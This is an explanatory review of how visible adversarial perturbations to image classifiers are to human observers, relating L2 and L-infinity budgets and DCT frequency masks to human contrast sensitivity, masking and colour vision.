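# Visibility of Low-Frequency and High-Frequency Adversarial Perturbations

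## Norm budgets, spatial frequency and what counts as visible

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, usually an image, that makes a machine-learning classifier give the wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In an early demonstration, Christian Szegedy and colleagues slightly changed the pixel values of images that a leading classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier then gave different labels, although the two versions typically looked the same to a person. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) credit that result with much of the field's interest in small changes. They prefer a wider definition, which counts any input that an attacker designed to make a model fail. The question of whether a perturbation is visible belongs to the narrower definition, which assumes an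 original image that someone has changed.

An adversarial perturbation can appear as broad, smooth blotches or as fine grain like television static. Researchers usually limit its size with a single number that does not distinguish between the two. To compare attacks fairly, they also need to know which of the two, if either, people notice first.

### The attacker's problem and its budget

Let x be an image, y its correct label and h the classifier. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, write the attacker's task as a search for the nearest image that fools the model:

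$$\min_{x'} \; D(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \neq y$$

Here D is some measure of the distance between the two images, and the attack succeeds if the distance comes out below a small limit. Most papers on defences turn the problem around. They fix the limit in advance and let the attacker do as much damage as possible inside it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L(x + \delta, y)$$

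δ is the perturbation, L is a loss that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers. Researchers usually score an attack by its success rate, the share of test images on which it makes the classifier err as intended. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

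The double bars around δ denote a norm, which is a way to boil a long list of pixel changes down to one size. An ordinary digital image stores each brightness or colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is a grey level. Many papers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 16/255 means 16 grey levels. For an image with N values, three measures recur:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{RMS} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

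The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The RMS change is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values, which gives a typical change per value.

Two perturbations can have the same L2 norm but different L-infinity norms. In a patch of four grey pixels, one perturbation might shift the pixels by +4, −4, +4 and −4 grey levels, while another shifts a single pixel by +8. Both have an L2 norm of 8 and an RMS change of 4, but their L-infinity norms are 4 and 8. An L2 budget of 8 permits both, whereas an L-infinity budget of 4 permits only the first.

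A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values across its three colour channels. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 16 grey levels has an L-infinity norm of 16, an RMS change of 16 and an L2 norm of about 8,290 grey levels (32.5 on the 0 to 1 scale). L2 budgets are hard to compare across image sizes because the L2 norm grows with the size of the image even when the change per pixel stays the same. The RMS change doesn't have this problem, and it never exceeds the L-infinity norm.

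Researchers measure perturbations with a norm because it is easy to compute and serves as a proxy for what people can see. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a sufficiently small norm guarantees an indistinguishable image. They argue, however, that this guarantee is of little help at the budgets people use in practice, because the norm is a poor guide to what observers see.

### Spatial frequency and the low-frequency restriction

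Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. A clear sky that pales towards the horizon has low spatial frequency, and the weave of a jacket has high spatial frequency. For an observer, the relevant unit is cycles per degree, the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of visual angle. This number rises as the observer moves away from the screen, because each degree then covers more of the image.

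To control the frequencies in a perturbation, attackers mostly use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of cosine patterns and which also underlies the JPEG format. For one channel X of d by d pixels, the transform gives a table V of the same size:

$$V_{u,w} = s_u \, s_w \sum_{p=0}^{d-1} \sum_{q=0}^{d-1} \cos\!\left[\frac{\pi u (2p+1)}{2d}\right] \cos\!\left[\frac{\pi w (2q+1)}{2d}\right] X_{p,q}$$

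The sums run over the pixel rows p and columns q. Each entry of V is a coefficient that gives the strength of one pattern. The pattern with indices u and w goes through u/2 cycles from top to bottom and w/2 cycles from left to right, so small indices correspond to patterns that vary slowly across the image, and the pattern with both indices at zero is a uniform shift in brightness. The scaling factor s is √(1/d) for index zero and √(2/d) for every other index. This scaling makes the transform preserve the L2 norm exactly, so an L2 budget on pixels is the same budget on coefficients. The transform does not generally preserve the L-infinity norm. An inverse DCT turns V back into the image.

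To restrict a perturbation to low frequencies, the attacker takes its DCT, sets every coefficient outside the top-left corner of the table, which holds the lowest frequencies, to zero, and transforms back. Papers state the size of that corner in two ways. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, keep the lowest n by n coefficients of a d by d image. Guo and colleagues keep a fraction r along each axis, so n = rd and a share r² of the coefficients survives. With d = 299 and n = 128, the share is 128²/299², or 18.3%. With Guo and colleagues' favoured r = 1/8, it is 1/64, or about 1.6%.

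"Low-frequency" perturbations can still contain fine detail. At n = 128, the highest-frequency pattern that the low-frequency mask keeps completes a cycle in under 5 pixels. At n = 32, the tightest setting that Sharma and colleagues tried, a cycle takes about 19 pixels. Their high-frequency mask keeps the same number of coefficients by removing the lowest-frequency square of the table, which leaves an L-shaped border about 29 rows and columns wide for n = 128. This border includes patterns that vary very fast in one direction and hardly at all in the other. A comparison between "low" and "high" in this literature is therefore between two particular sets of patterns, and other papers draw the line elsewhere.

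Attackers restrict perturbations to low frequencies partly because this shrinks the space they must search. Guo and colleagues needed 2 to 4 times fewer queries to the target model with this restriction. Sharma and colleagues also found that low-frequency perturbations made on one model fool other, defended models more often than unrestricted ones do, at least on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). They found no such gain between undefended models.

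### Three questions about visibility

Claims that a perturbation is "imperceptible" run together three questions, and the answers can differ for one and the same image.

Gilmer and colleagues reserve the word "indistinguishable" for changes that an observer cannot detect with the original at hand, because the word implies a comparison with a starting point. They add that detection depends on how long the observer may look and how much they want to find a difference. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which 26 volunteers saw pairs of face photographs side by side, 30 pairs at each of three noise budgets, and had to say which one was perturbed or that both were the same. At 4/255 the paper reports performance at chance level. Chance is hard to define in this design, though, since an honest volunteer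 who saw no difference would pick "both the same" every time and score zero.

An attacker who uploads a picture to a website rarely supplies the original, so asking whether the image looks wrong on its own is often more realistic than comparing it with the original. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines such a test for attacks that no norm constrains. People rate how modified each image appears, and an attack counts as imperceptible if the average rating of its images is within a tolerance of the average for real ones. In a study with 346 participants, none of the six attacks tested met that standard.

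Fazlija and colleagues set a separate condition that the label most annotators choose for an image must stay the same after perturbation. A clearly visible perturbation can meet this condition. Sharma and colleagues judged their low-frequency perturbations with n of 128 or less to be perceptible at an L-infinity budget of 16/255, but any viewer could still recognize a standing woman in one of the perturbed photographs.

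Whether a perturbation must be indistinguishable or only preserve content depends on the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues imagine someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past an automated copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate cropping or obvious distortion as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real system where an attacker would strictly need an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. This is a serious objection to treating invisibility as a security requirement, but they accept the weaker claim that many attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, if only because it takes longer for someone to catch them.

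Some experiments mix two questions: whether people can tell a perturbed image from its original, and whether they can detect a perturbation in a single image. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people single images of birds and asked whether each was perturbed. People did poorly at L-infinity budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, were right more often than not from 4/255, and reached over 80% accuracy at 8/255. But each set of 50 images contained five versions of ten photographs, one clean and four perturbed, so participants could compare versions from memory, which made the task partly a test of comparison.

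*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that take both images and text, reports a much lower figure from a similar task. Participants labelled 50 images, half of them perturbed, and flagged only 27.4% of the perturbed ones at a budget of 8 grey levels and 42% at a budget of 16. The attacks, images and instructions all differed from Redgrave and Czajka's, so the gap can't be attributed to spatial frequency, but it does show that the budget alone is a weak predictor of what people will notice.

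### Thresholds and the forced-choice test

The results of the two studies of single images also depend on how readily participants answer "perturbed". Someone who gives that answer every time catches 100% of the perturbed images, and a cautious participant catches few, even if both see equally well. In *Two choices good, four choices better*, a study of depth perception in children, Vancleef, Read and colleagues (2018) explain that answers to a yes/no question depend on the observer's private criterion for saying yes, and that the standard remedy is a forced-choice test. The observer sees two or more stimuli, knows that one contains the signal, and must pick it. Because the observer cannot answer "none", willingness to say yes no longer affects the result.

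With two alternatives, an observer who sees nothing still scores 50% by guessing. Vancleef and colleagues set the threshold at 75% correct. One interpretation is that the observer detects the signal on half the trials and guesses correctly on half of the rest. To find the threshold, the researchers make the next trial harder by a small step after each correct answer, and easier by a step three times as large after each wrong one. The procedure settles where the observer is right three times out of four, because the harder and easier steps then balance.

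The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that observers detect at a stated rate, such as 75%. To measure it for a perturbation, an experimenter would vary the strength of one pattern and record how many grey levels it needs before people can pick out the altered image. Repeating this for patterns of different spatial frequencies leads to the contrast sensitivity function, which plots human sensitivity against frequency.

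Research on image metrics uses the same vocabulary for different tasks, which can mislead a reader who moves between the two literatures. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, call it a two-alternative forced choice when a person sees an original patch and two distorted copies and says which copy is closer. Such a trial has no correct answer and measures no threshold. Their test of just-noticeable differences shows the original and one distorted copy for a second each, with a 250-millisecond gap, and asks whether they are the same. That is nearer to detection, but it is a yes/no question again. (They do include identical pairs, which reveal observers who say "different" too readily.)

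### Which frequencies, at equal norm?

The study of vision-language attacks also compared four attacks, all at an L-infinity budget of 16. Each of ten participants saw ten images from each attack and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because every image was perturbed and participants had to choose exactly half, these percentages are relative rankings, not detection rates. Still, attacks with the same budget differed widely in how perturbed their images looked to participants.

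Spatial frequency may explain part of that difference, but researchers disagree about whether low or high frequencies are more visible. Sharma and colleagues found smooth, low-frequency changes fairly visible at 16/255, a budget many had assumed to be imperceptible. *DASH* (2025) lists a method that penalises low-frequency changes in order to stay hidden. By contrast, *SRAP* (2026), which uses perturbations to protect photographs against face-swapping, reports that fine-grained patterns can remain visible despite the cap on each pixel's change. *IDATA* (2026) attributes visible artefacts to high frequencies and confines its changes to low ones, but it works in the compressed internal representation of an image generator, where frequency does not necessarily correspond to frequency in pixels.

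If the visibility of a perturbation depends on its spatial frequency as well as its norm, then success rates at a fixed norm compare attacks that are not equally visible, and an attack may seem stronger partly because its perturbation is more visible. Which frequencies do people see first at equal norm, and does accounting for this change how strong an attack seems?

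## How human sensitivity depends on spatial frequency

Vision scientists study a simpler version of this question with gratings. A grating is a set of parallel stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave around a fixed average, so it has a single spatial frequency, much as one DCT pattern does. Experimenters show gratings on an otherwise blank screen and find the faintest one people can detect at each frequency. These results are a useful starting point, but they don't carry over directly to a perturbed photograph, which mixes many frequencies on a busy background.

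### Measuring the contrast sensitivity function

The strength of a grating is its contrast:

$$C = \frac{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}{2\,L_{\text{mean}}}$$

L is luminance, the light the screen gives off, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Sensitivity is one divided by the threshold, the lowest contrast an observer can detect, so an observer who needs 2% contrast has a sensitivity of 50.

Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, made the classic measurements using themselves as observers. They looked with one eye at a bright screen on which a grating appeared and disappeared every two seconds, and adjusted its contrast until the stripes were barely detectable. In a window 2 degrees wide, sensitivity peaked at 4 cycles per degree and fell at lower and higher frequencies. Widening the window to 10 degrees raised sensitivity substantially below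 3 cycles per degree, so part of the drop at low frequencies came from having too few stripes in view.

A forced-choice test avoids a weakness of the adjustment method, in which each observer decides what counts as visible. Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, showed about 20 observers a faint patch of stripes in one quadrant of a screen and asked them which quadrant it was in. The observers could look for as long as they liked. A computer set the contrast of each trial based on earlier answers and used 25 to 35 trials to estimate the contrast at which people were right 81% of the time. At ordinary screen brightness, observers reliably detected patches of 2% to 3% contrast at the frequencies they saw best, 1 to 2 cycles per degree.

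That peak is lower than Campbell and Robson's, probably because Wuerger and colleagues varied the patch size. They kept the number of visible stripes constant, so a patch was 4 degrees across at 0.5 cycles per degree but only a third of a degree across at 6. Bigger patches are easier to see, so this design favours low frequencies. A perturbation that covers a whole photograph has the same area at every frequency, so the fixed window is a better guide. *Beauty and the beholder*, a study of visual preference, puts the population's average peak at or near 4 cycles per degree, with individual peaks between 2 and 6. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard human curve that peaks around 4 to 6.

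The most complete current model comes from Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024), in *castleCSF*, who fitted one set of parameters to 18 datasets. For the effect of spatial frequency f they use a parabola on logarithmic axes:

$$\frac{S(f)}{S_{\max}} = 10^{-(\log_{10} f - \log_{10} f_{\max})^2 / 2^{b}}$$

Here f_max is the frequency of the peak and b sets the width of the curve. On the low-frequency side, the curve departs from the parabola at a certain depth below the peak and levels off, so it is steeper above the peak than below it. The model's typical error is 3.59 dB, or a factor of about 1.5. Watson and Ahumada (2005) fitted an earlier model to the ModelFest data in *A standard model for foveal detection of spatial contrast*. In those data, 16 observers judged 43 patterns, and one standard deviation between observers was also a factor of about 1.5. A perturbation just below one person's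 threshold can therefore be above another's.

Sensitivity falls on the two sides of the curve for different reasons. In central vision, optical blur in the eye can explain the whole fall at high frequencies, at least for patches with a fixed number of stripes. *castleCSF* attributes the fall at low frequencies to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring parts of the visual system damp each other's response to gradual changes in brightness across an image. This inhibition weakens when the pattern flickers, and the low-frequency side of the curve then flattens. The flicker result suggests that a viewer who flips between an original and its perturbed copy will notice smooth changes more easily than one who sees the two side by side, although none of these experiments used perturbed photographs.

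Papers on adversarial images often simplify this to the claim that people are more sensitive to low frequencies, as *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) does. The claim holds between 4 and 30 cycles per degree, but below the peak, sensitivity to still patterns falls as frequency decreases.

The Campbell-Robson chart, in which stripes become finer in one direction and fainter in the other, cannot establish an individual viewer's contrast sensitivity function. Textbooks use it to illustrate the function, on the idea that the edge where the stripes vanish traces the viewer's own curve. Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity Function*, compared that edge with a proper measurement of the function in 170 participants and found that the two differ.

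Comparing these thresholds with perturbation budgets requires converting grey levels to contrast. Light output on most monitors grows roughly as the 2.2 power of the pixel value, so a ripple of one grey level either side of mid-grey (128) has a contrast of about 1.7%, and a ripple of 16 grey levels about 27%. A threshold of 2% to 3% is between one and two grey levels. On a blank background, the sensitivity curve therefore matters most for small budgets, where some frequencies fall below threshold and others do not. At 16/255, a ripple near the peak is about ten times over threshold. The curve is a weaker guide there because gratings of different frequencies, when well above threshold, differ less in apparent contrast than in threshold.

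### From DCT index to cycles per degree

The sensitivity curve is in cycles per degree, whereas attack papers describe their masks by DCT index. At p pixels per degree of visual angle, an image of d pixels is d/p degrees wide. Dividing the k/2 cycles of the DCT pattern with index k by that width gives

$$f = \frac{k \times p}{2d}$$

Ahumada and Peterson use the same relation in *Luminance-Model-Based DCT Quantization for Color Image Compression* to decide how coarsely a compression program may store each coefficient. A pattern that varies both vertically and horizontally has the frequency √(f₁² + f₂²), where f₁ and f₂ are its frequencies in the two directions, so the far corner of a square mask reaches about 1.4 times the highest frequency along either axis.

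The number of pixels per degree depends on the screen and the viewer's distance from it. A monitor with 96 pixels per inch shows about 33 pixels per degree from 50 cm away. The same monitor shows 64 from just under a metre away, the figure that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues treat as typical of modern displays. For a 299-pixel image, this gives the following values for the masks of Sharma and colleagues.

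| Part of the DCT table | At 33 pixels per degree | At 64 pixels per degree |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the low-frequency mask, n = 32 | 1.8 cycles per degree | 3.4 cycles per degree |
| Edge of the low-frequency mask, n = 128 | 7.1 | 13.7 |
| Start of the matching high-frequency border (index 270) | 14.9 | 28.9 |
| Finest pattern the image can hold | 16.5 | 32 |

At either distance the n = 128 mask includes the whole band that people see best. It does more than include it. Three quarters of the mask's 16,384 coefficients have at least one index of 64 or more, and at 33 pixels per degree those patterns lie between about 3.5 and 10 cycles per degree. A perturbation that spread its strength evenly over the mask would sit mostly around the peak of human sensitivity. (Attacks don't spread their strength evenly, so this is only a rough guide.)

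The n = 32 mask, by contrast, stops at 1.8 cycles per degree from 50 cm, on the gentle slope below the peak. Ahumada and Peterson's fit to an older set of grating measurements puts the peak at 5.5 cycles per degree for a screen of 100 cd/m². In this fit, sensitivity is a little over 40% of the peak at 1.8 cycles per degree and about half at 15 cycles per degree, where the high-frequency border begins. Their other fit, to thresholds that 15 people gave for DCT patterns on a computer display, falls faster, to under a third of the peak at 15 cycles per degree. The two fits may differ because of the display, the smaller patterns or uncorrected eyesight. Together, they suggest that from 50 cm a grating at the edge of the n = 32 mask is about as hard to detect as one of the same contrast from the high-frequency border.

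When the viewer moves back to 64 pixels per degree, the two sensitivities are no longer equal. The edge of the n = 32 mask moves up to 3.4 cycles per degree, where the fit to the grating measurements gives 85% of peak sensitivity. The high-frequency border starts at 29 cycles per degree, where the same fit gives about a sixth of peak. Moving back makes fine noise harder to see and, over this range, makes smooth blotches easier to see.

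If a mask keeps the lowest fraction r of the frequencies along each axis, its cutoff is r × p/2 cycles per degree for any image size, where p is the number of pixels per degree. With the r = 1/8 used by Guo and colleagues, the cutoff is about 2 cycles per degree at 33 pixels per degree. At 64 pixels per degree it is 4, where the average observer's sensitivity peaks.

At a given viewing distance, an image shown at its native size has higher spatial frequencies on a denser screen. Wuerger and colleagues used a tablet panel that had 165 pixels per degree when viewed from 91 cm. On that panel, a 299-pixel image at native size would be less than 2 degrees wide. The n = 32 mask would end at 8.8 cycles per degree, and the high-frequency border would begin at about 74, more than twice the highest frequency in any of the 18 datasets behind Ashraf and colleagues' model. A perturbation in the same image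 file can therefore be visible on one screen and invisible on another.

### Small images on large screens

Many experiments on adversarial examples use photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, such as those in CIFAR-10. These images are about one degree wide at native size on a monitor with 33 pixels per degree. That is too small to judge comfortably, so people enlarge them.

Enlarging an image lowers all its spatial frequencies, measured in cycles per degree. An image d pixels wide that spans W degrees has a maximum frequency of d/(2W) cycles per degree, or 16/W for a 32-pixel image. If a 32-pixel image spans 4 degrees, noise that alternates from one pixel to the next has a frequency of 4 cycles per degree, at the peak of human sensitivity. If the image spans 9 degrees, the size of a 299-pixel photograph viewed from 50 cm, the same noise has a frequency of 1.8 cycles per degree. The noise is still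 at the image's highest DCT frequency, so a high-frequency mask would keep it, but the steep drop in sensitivity that hides fine noise in larger photographs starts well above 4 cycles per degree.

The way software enlarges an image also affects how visible its noise is. If each pixel becomes a hard-edged block, alternating pixels form a square wave, which is the sum of a sine wave at the same frequency and weaker sine waves at three times that frequency, five times, and so on. Campbell and Robson found that observers were 1.28 times as sensitive to square-wave gratings as to sine-wave gratings. This is very close to 4/π (1.27), the ratio of the contrast of the square wave's main sine wave to the contrast of the square wave itself. Below about 0.8 cycles per degree, the advantage was much larger because the finer waves were also visible. Blocky enlargement therefore makes pixel noise at least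 a quarter easier to detect than smooth stripes of the same contrast.

Ho and Wookey attacked 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and saw "rainbow snow" in the smooth areas of some of them. Most of the attacked images looked the same as the originals to them, but they were the only judges and did not measure visibility thresholds.

### Area, brightness and gaze

People combine faint signals over space, so a weak pattern is easier to see when it covers more of the screen. Wuerger and colleagues measured this by showing the same stripes in patches of three sizes. At 2, 4 and 6 cycles per degree, the log of the contrast threshold fell linearly with log area, with slopes between −0.29 and −0.47. Doubling the area therefore lowered the threshold by 18% to 28%, and a tenfold increase lowered it by a factor of 2 to 3. Baldwin and Meese first mapped each participant's sensitivity across the visual field and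 boosted the contrast where sensitivity was low. They report a weaker, fourth-root rule, under which the area must grow sixteenfold to halve the threshold.

The gain runs out at a critical area, beyond which more of the pattern doesn't help. In Ashraf and colleagues' model the effect of area a on sensitivity is

$$S_{\text{area}} \propto \sqrt{\frac{a}{a + a_c}}$$

where a_c is the critical area. Sensitivity grows with the square root of the area while the pattern is small, reaches 71% of its ceiling when a equals a_c, and flattens out after that. The critical area shrinks as frequency rises, so fine stripes stop gaining early while broad ones keep gaining over a much larger region.

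The size of a smooth region in a photograph determines which perturbations become easier to see through summation across cycles. An open sky is large enough for this to help with a faint low-frequency pattern. A patch of wall 2 degrees wide holds fewer than four cycles at 1.8 cycles per degree, and Campbell and Robson noted that thresholds rise significantly when fewer than four cycles are visible. The same patch holds 14 cycles at 7 cycles per degree, enough for a finer pattern to reach roughly its full visibility. Texture also breaks up a region, but summation predicts visibility less well there because these experiments measured it on blank backgrounds.

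Screen brightness affects sensitivity a lot in dim light but only a little at normal levels. In Wuerger and colleagues' data, a tenfold drop in the light reaching the eye doubled the threshold at 0.5 cycles per degree and nearly tripled it at 6. But peak sensitivity was 46 at 20 cd/m² and 51 at 200 cd/m², so adjusting an ordinary monitor within that range changes little. Sensitivity varies more between the dark and light regions of a single photograph, and shadows reduce the visibility of fine noise more than that of smooth blotches.

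Shadows do not necessarily hide perturbations. On a monitor whose white is 200 cd/m², a pixel value of 128 gives about 44 cd/m² and a value of 32 gives about 2. One grey level changes the light by roughly 7% at 32, about four times the 1.7% change at 128, while peak sensitivity was only about a quarter lower at 2 cd/m² than at 200. An observer whose eyes had adapted to the shadow would therefore see a given change in pixel values more easily there than in mid-grey. In a real photograph, glare from brighter areas and reflections of room light on the screen reduce this advantage, and may remove it. A dark, textured area such as foliage hides a perturbation better than a smooth shadow does.

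Sensitivity also decreases with distance from the point of gaze, and it decreases faster for fine patterns than for coarse ones. In *Population receptive field (pRF) measurements of chromatic responses in human visual cortex*, five observers had lower sensitivity at 8 degrees from the centre of gaze than at 2 degrees. From 50 cm, the corner of a 299-pixel photograph is over 6 degrees from its middle. Someone who glances at the middle may still notice a smooth blotch in a corner of the sky, but would have to look at the corner to see fine noise there. Wuerger and colleagues let their observers move their eyes freely, so their thresholds apply to a careful search.

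### Colour

The visual system separates an image into a brightness signal and two colour signals, one running from red to green and the other from yellow to violet. Brightness sensitivity peaks at middle frequencies, while colour sensitivity is highest for broad patterns and falls steadily as they become finer. In Wuerger and colleagues' fitted curves at 200 cd/m², sensitivity to yellow-violet stripes drops by a factor of 3 between 0.5 and 2 cycles per degree and sensitivity to red-green stripes drops by a factor of 2.3, while brightness sensitivity nearly doubles. Sensitivities can be compared only within each colour direction, because the units of contrast for different directions have no common scale.

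People stop seeing fine colour detail at a lower spatial frequency than fine brightness detail. *castleCSF* cites an estimate that people can see red-green stripes of equal brightness up to about 12 cycles per degree. The colour data behind the model show a cut-off of at least 32 cycles per degree, because the stripes in those experiments also varied slightly in brightness, which observers could use to see them.

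This leakage matters for adversarial noise. An attack that changes the red, green and blue values of each pixel independently produces speckle that varies in brightness as well as colour. Ashraf and colleagues combine the three signals in one sum:

$$E = \sum_{c} (S_c\, C_c)^2$$

Ashraf and colleagues' model multiplies contrast C by sensitivity S for each of brightness, red-green and yellow-violet, then combines the three products into a total, E. The observer detects the pattern when E reaches 1. A perturbation at 71% of threshold in brightness and 71% in one colour direction is therefore just visible, though neither part would be visible alone. Wuerger and colleagues' earlier model combines the signals more weakly, with an exponent of 3.5 instead of 2, so each part would have to reach 82%. In both models, colour adds little to the visibility of fine speckle, but colour alone can make a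 broad tint visible.

Colour vision is more sensitive to low spatial frequencies, which may explain why Ho and Wookey had little success confining an attack to colour. They reasoned that people notice changes in brightness more than changes in colour. Their first version seldom found an adversarial example. A cruder version did, but in their judgement it looked worse than the ordinary attack, with more coloured speckle in smooth areas. Keeping the colour roughly constant and changing the brightness worked better. The advice to hide changes in colour comes from television and image compression, where the colour detail is fine, but on a 32-pixel image that fills several degrees of visual angle, even the smallest colour detail is coarse.

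### Masking by texture

Everything so far concerns patterns on plain backgrounds. When the background already contains texture or edges, the detection threshold rises, an effect called masking. The size of the rise depends on how similar the frequencies of the background and the added pattern are. *Sustained and transient mechanisms in human vision* (Legge, 1978) tested detection of a grating on top of a stronger one. For signals of 3, 6 and 12 cycles per degree, masking was greatest when the two gratings had the same frequency, and it weakened as their frequencies moved apart.

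Campbell and Robson's experiment with square waves suggests that a threefold difference in spatial frequency can be enough to prevent measurable masking. They alternated a sine grating with a square-wave grating whose fundamental component had the same contrast, and raised the contrast of both until the observer could tell them apart. At 8 cycles per degree, this took about 40 times the threshold contrast. The observer noticed the difference just when the square wave's next component, at 24 cycles per degree, reached the threshold it would have had on a blank screen, so the much stronger component at 8 cycles per degree had not measurably masked it.

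A fine texture such as gravel or a woven jacket can therefore hide fine noise, but a smooth blotch in the same place may remain visible because its frequency is far below that of the texture. To hide the blotch, the region needs variation at a similar scale, as in broken cloud. However, Legge found that masking was stronger and spread over a wider range of frequencies for signals below 1.5 cycles per degree. It was greatest from gratings at about 1.0 to 1.5 cycles per degree, which were finer than the signal, so a moderately finer texture can also hide a very broad blotch. A smooth patch causes almost no masking, so the blank-screen thresholds apply almost directly.

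Masking also weakens with longer viewing. In another of Legge's experiments, thresholds on a masking background kept falling as viewing time increased to a second or longer, although for the lowest-frequency signals (0.375 and 0.75 cycles per degree) they never reached the unmasked level. A perturbation that texture hides at a glance may therefore become visible with longer viewing.

*What is visible across the visual field?* reports that a pattern interferes much more with patterns in its own channel (brightness, red-green or blue-yellow) than with those in another. A mostly grey texture, such as bark or concrete, should therefore hide changes in brightness better than broad changes in colour.

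Noise can also interfere with recognising the object. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, asked 14 people to sort grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 categories, and added noise in one narrow frequency band at a time. People relied on a band one octave wide (a doubling of frequency), typically around 28 to 56 cycles per image, while neural networks used a band two to four times as wide. For a 299-pixel image, the n = 128 low-frequency mask covers the band that people need, since it extends to 64 cycles per image, while the matching high-frequency mask begins at 135. As perturbations get stronger, a low-frequency one would therefore make the object harder to identify before a high-frequency one did. At 16/255 on an ordinary photograph, the object can evidently still be recognised, as the woman can in Sharma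 and colleagues' example.

Ho and Wookey tried to exploit masking by changing only pixels that already differed from their neighbours by more than a set amount. In photographs with many such pixels, the result sometimes looked better to them than an ordinary attack. In photographs with large smooth areas, it looked worse because the attack had to concentrate its changes in the few pixels it could alter.

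## What a fixed norm leaves free

An attacker limited to a fixed L2 or L-infinity norm can still choose the pattern, so two perturbations with the same norm can fall on very different parts of the sensitivity curve. In the early 1990s, researchers at NASA and IBM measured visibility thresholds for single DCT patterns to decide how coarsely a program could compress photographs. Those thresholds give a rough idea of how much the choice of pattern affects visibility.

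### An L2 budget treats every frequency alike

The DCT preserves the L2 norm because of how its patterns combine. Write b_k for pattern k, with its scaling factors included, and D_k for its coefficient, so that the perturbation δ is the sum of all the D_k b_k. Each pattern then has an L2 norm of 1. Any two different patterns are orthogonal, which means that if you multiply them pixel by pixel, the products add up to zero. Squaring the perturbation and summing over the pixels i gives

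$$\sum_i \delta_i^2 = \sum_k \sum_l D_k D_l \sum_i b_{k,i}\, b_{l,i} = \sum_k D_k^2$$

The innermost sum is 1 when k and l are the same pattern and 0 otherwise, so only the squared coefficients remain. With two pixels, for example, changes of 3 and 1 grey levels become coefficients of 2.83 and 1.41, and the squares of each pair add up to 10.

A coefficient of 50 uses the same amount of an L2 budget whether it belongs to the broadest pattern or the finest. The attacker can also choose where to make the change. On a 299-pixel-square colour photograph, an L2 budget that allows an RMS change of one grey level across the whole image also allows an RMS change of about 37 grey levels in a single block of 8 by 8 pixels, if the rest of the image is unchanged.

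Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, argue that low-frequency changes do cost more. They use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and prove that

$$\|x - x'\|_1 \ge |X_0 - X'_0|$$

X₀ is the zero-frequency coefficient of the Fourier transform, which is closely related to the DCT. In their version it is the sum of all the pixel values. The inequality is correct, since a sum of absolute changes can't be smaller than the absolute value of their total. They infer that only low-frequency changes raise this lower bound, so an attacker who wants little distortion should change the high frequencies.

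The inference doesn't follow, because the same inequality holds for every frequency k:

$$|X_k - X'_k| = \Big|\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, e^{-2\pi j k i/d}\Big| \le \sum_i |x_i - x'_i|$$

Here d is the number of values, j is the square root of −1, and each exponential factor has size 1. In a row of eight pixels, adding one grey level to every pixel gives a perturbation with an L1 norm of 8 and changes the zero-frequency coefficient X₀ by 8. Alternately adding and subtracting one grey level also gives an L1 norm of 8, and changes the highest-frequency coefficient by 8. The L2 norms match too. At a fixed L2 norm, the L1 norm depends on how evenly the change is spread over the pixels, and both patterns spread it evenly. A smooth wave that completes whole cycles across the image doesn't change X₀, so the proposition gives no useful lower bound for most low-frequency perturbations.

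Wang and colleagues also ran four attacks on 200 CIFAR-10 photographs and found the largest changes at middle and high frequencies. But they divided each coefficient's change by its original value. Photographs usually have small coefficients at high frequencies, so a perturbation of equal strength at every frequency would produce a similar pattern.

### An L-infinity budget fixes the peak

An L-infinity budget of ε limits each change but lets the attacker vary the energy (the sum of the squared changes). If every value changes by +ε or −ε, the RMS change is ε. A sine wave that peaks at ε has an RMS change of 0.71ε, which gives it half as much energy. A DCT pattern that varies both vertically and horizontally is a product of two waves, so if it peaks at ε, its RMS change is 0.5ε.

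Ordinary attacks tend towards the first case. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, plotted the pixel changes in a universal perturbation (one perturbation that fools a classifier on most images) with a cap of 10 grey levels, and found that the values clustered near the cap.

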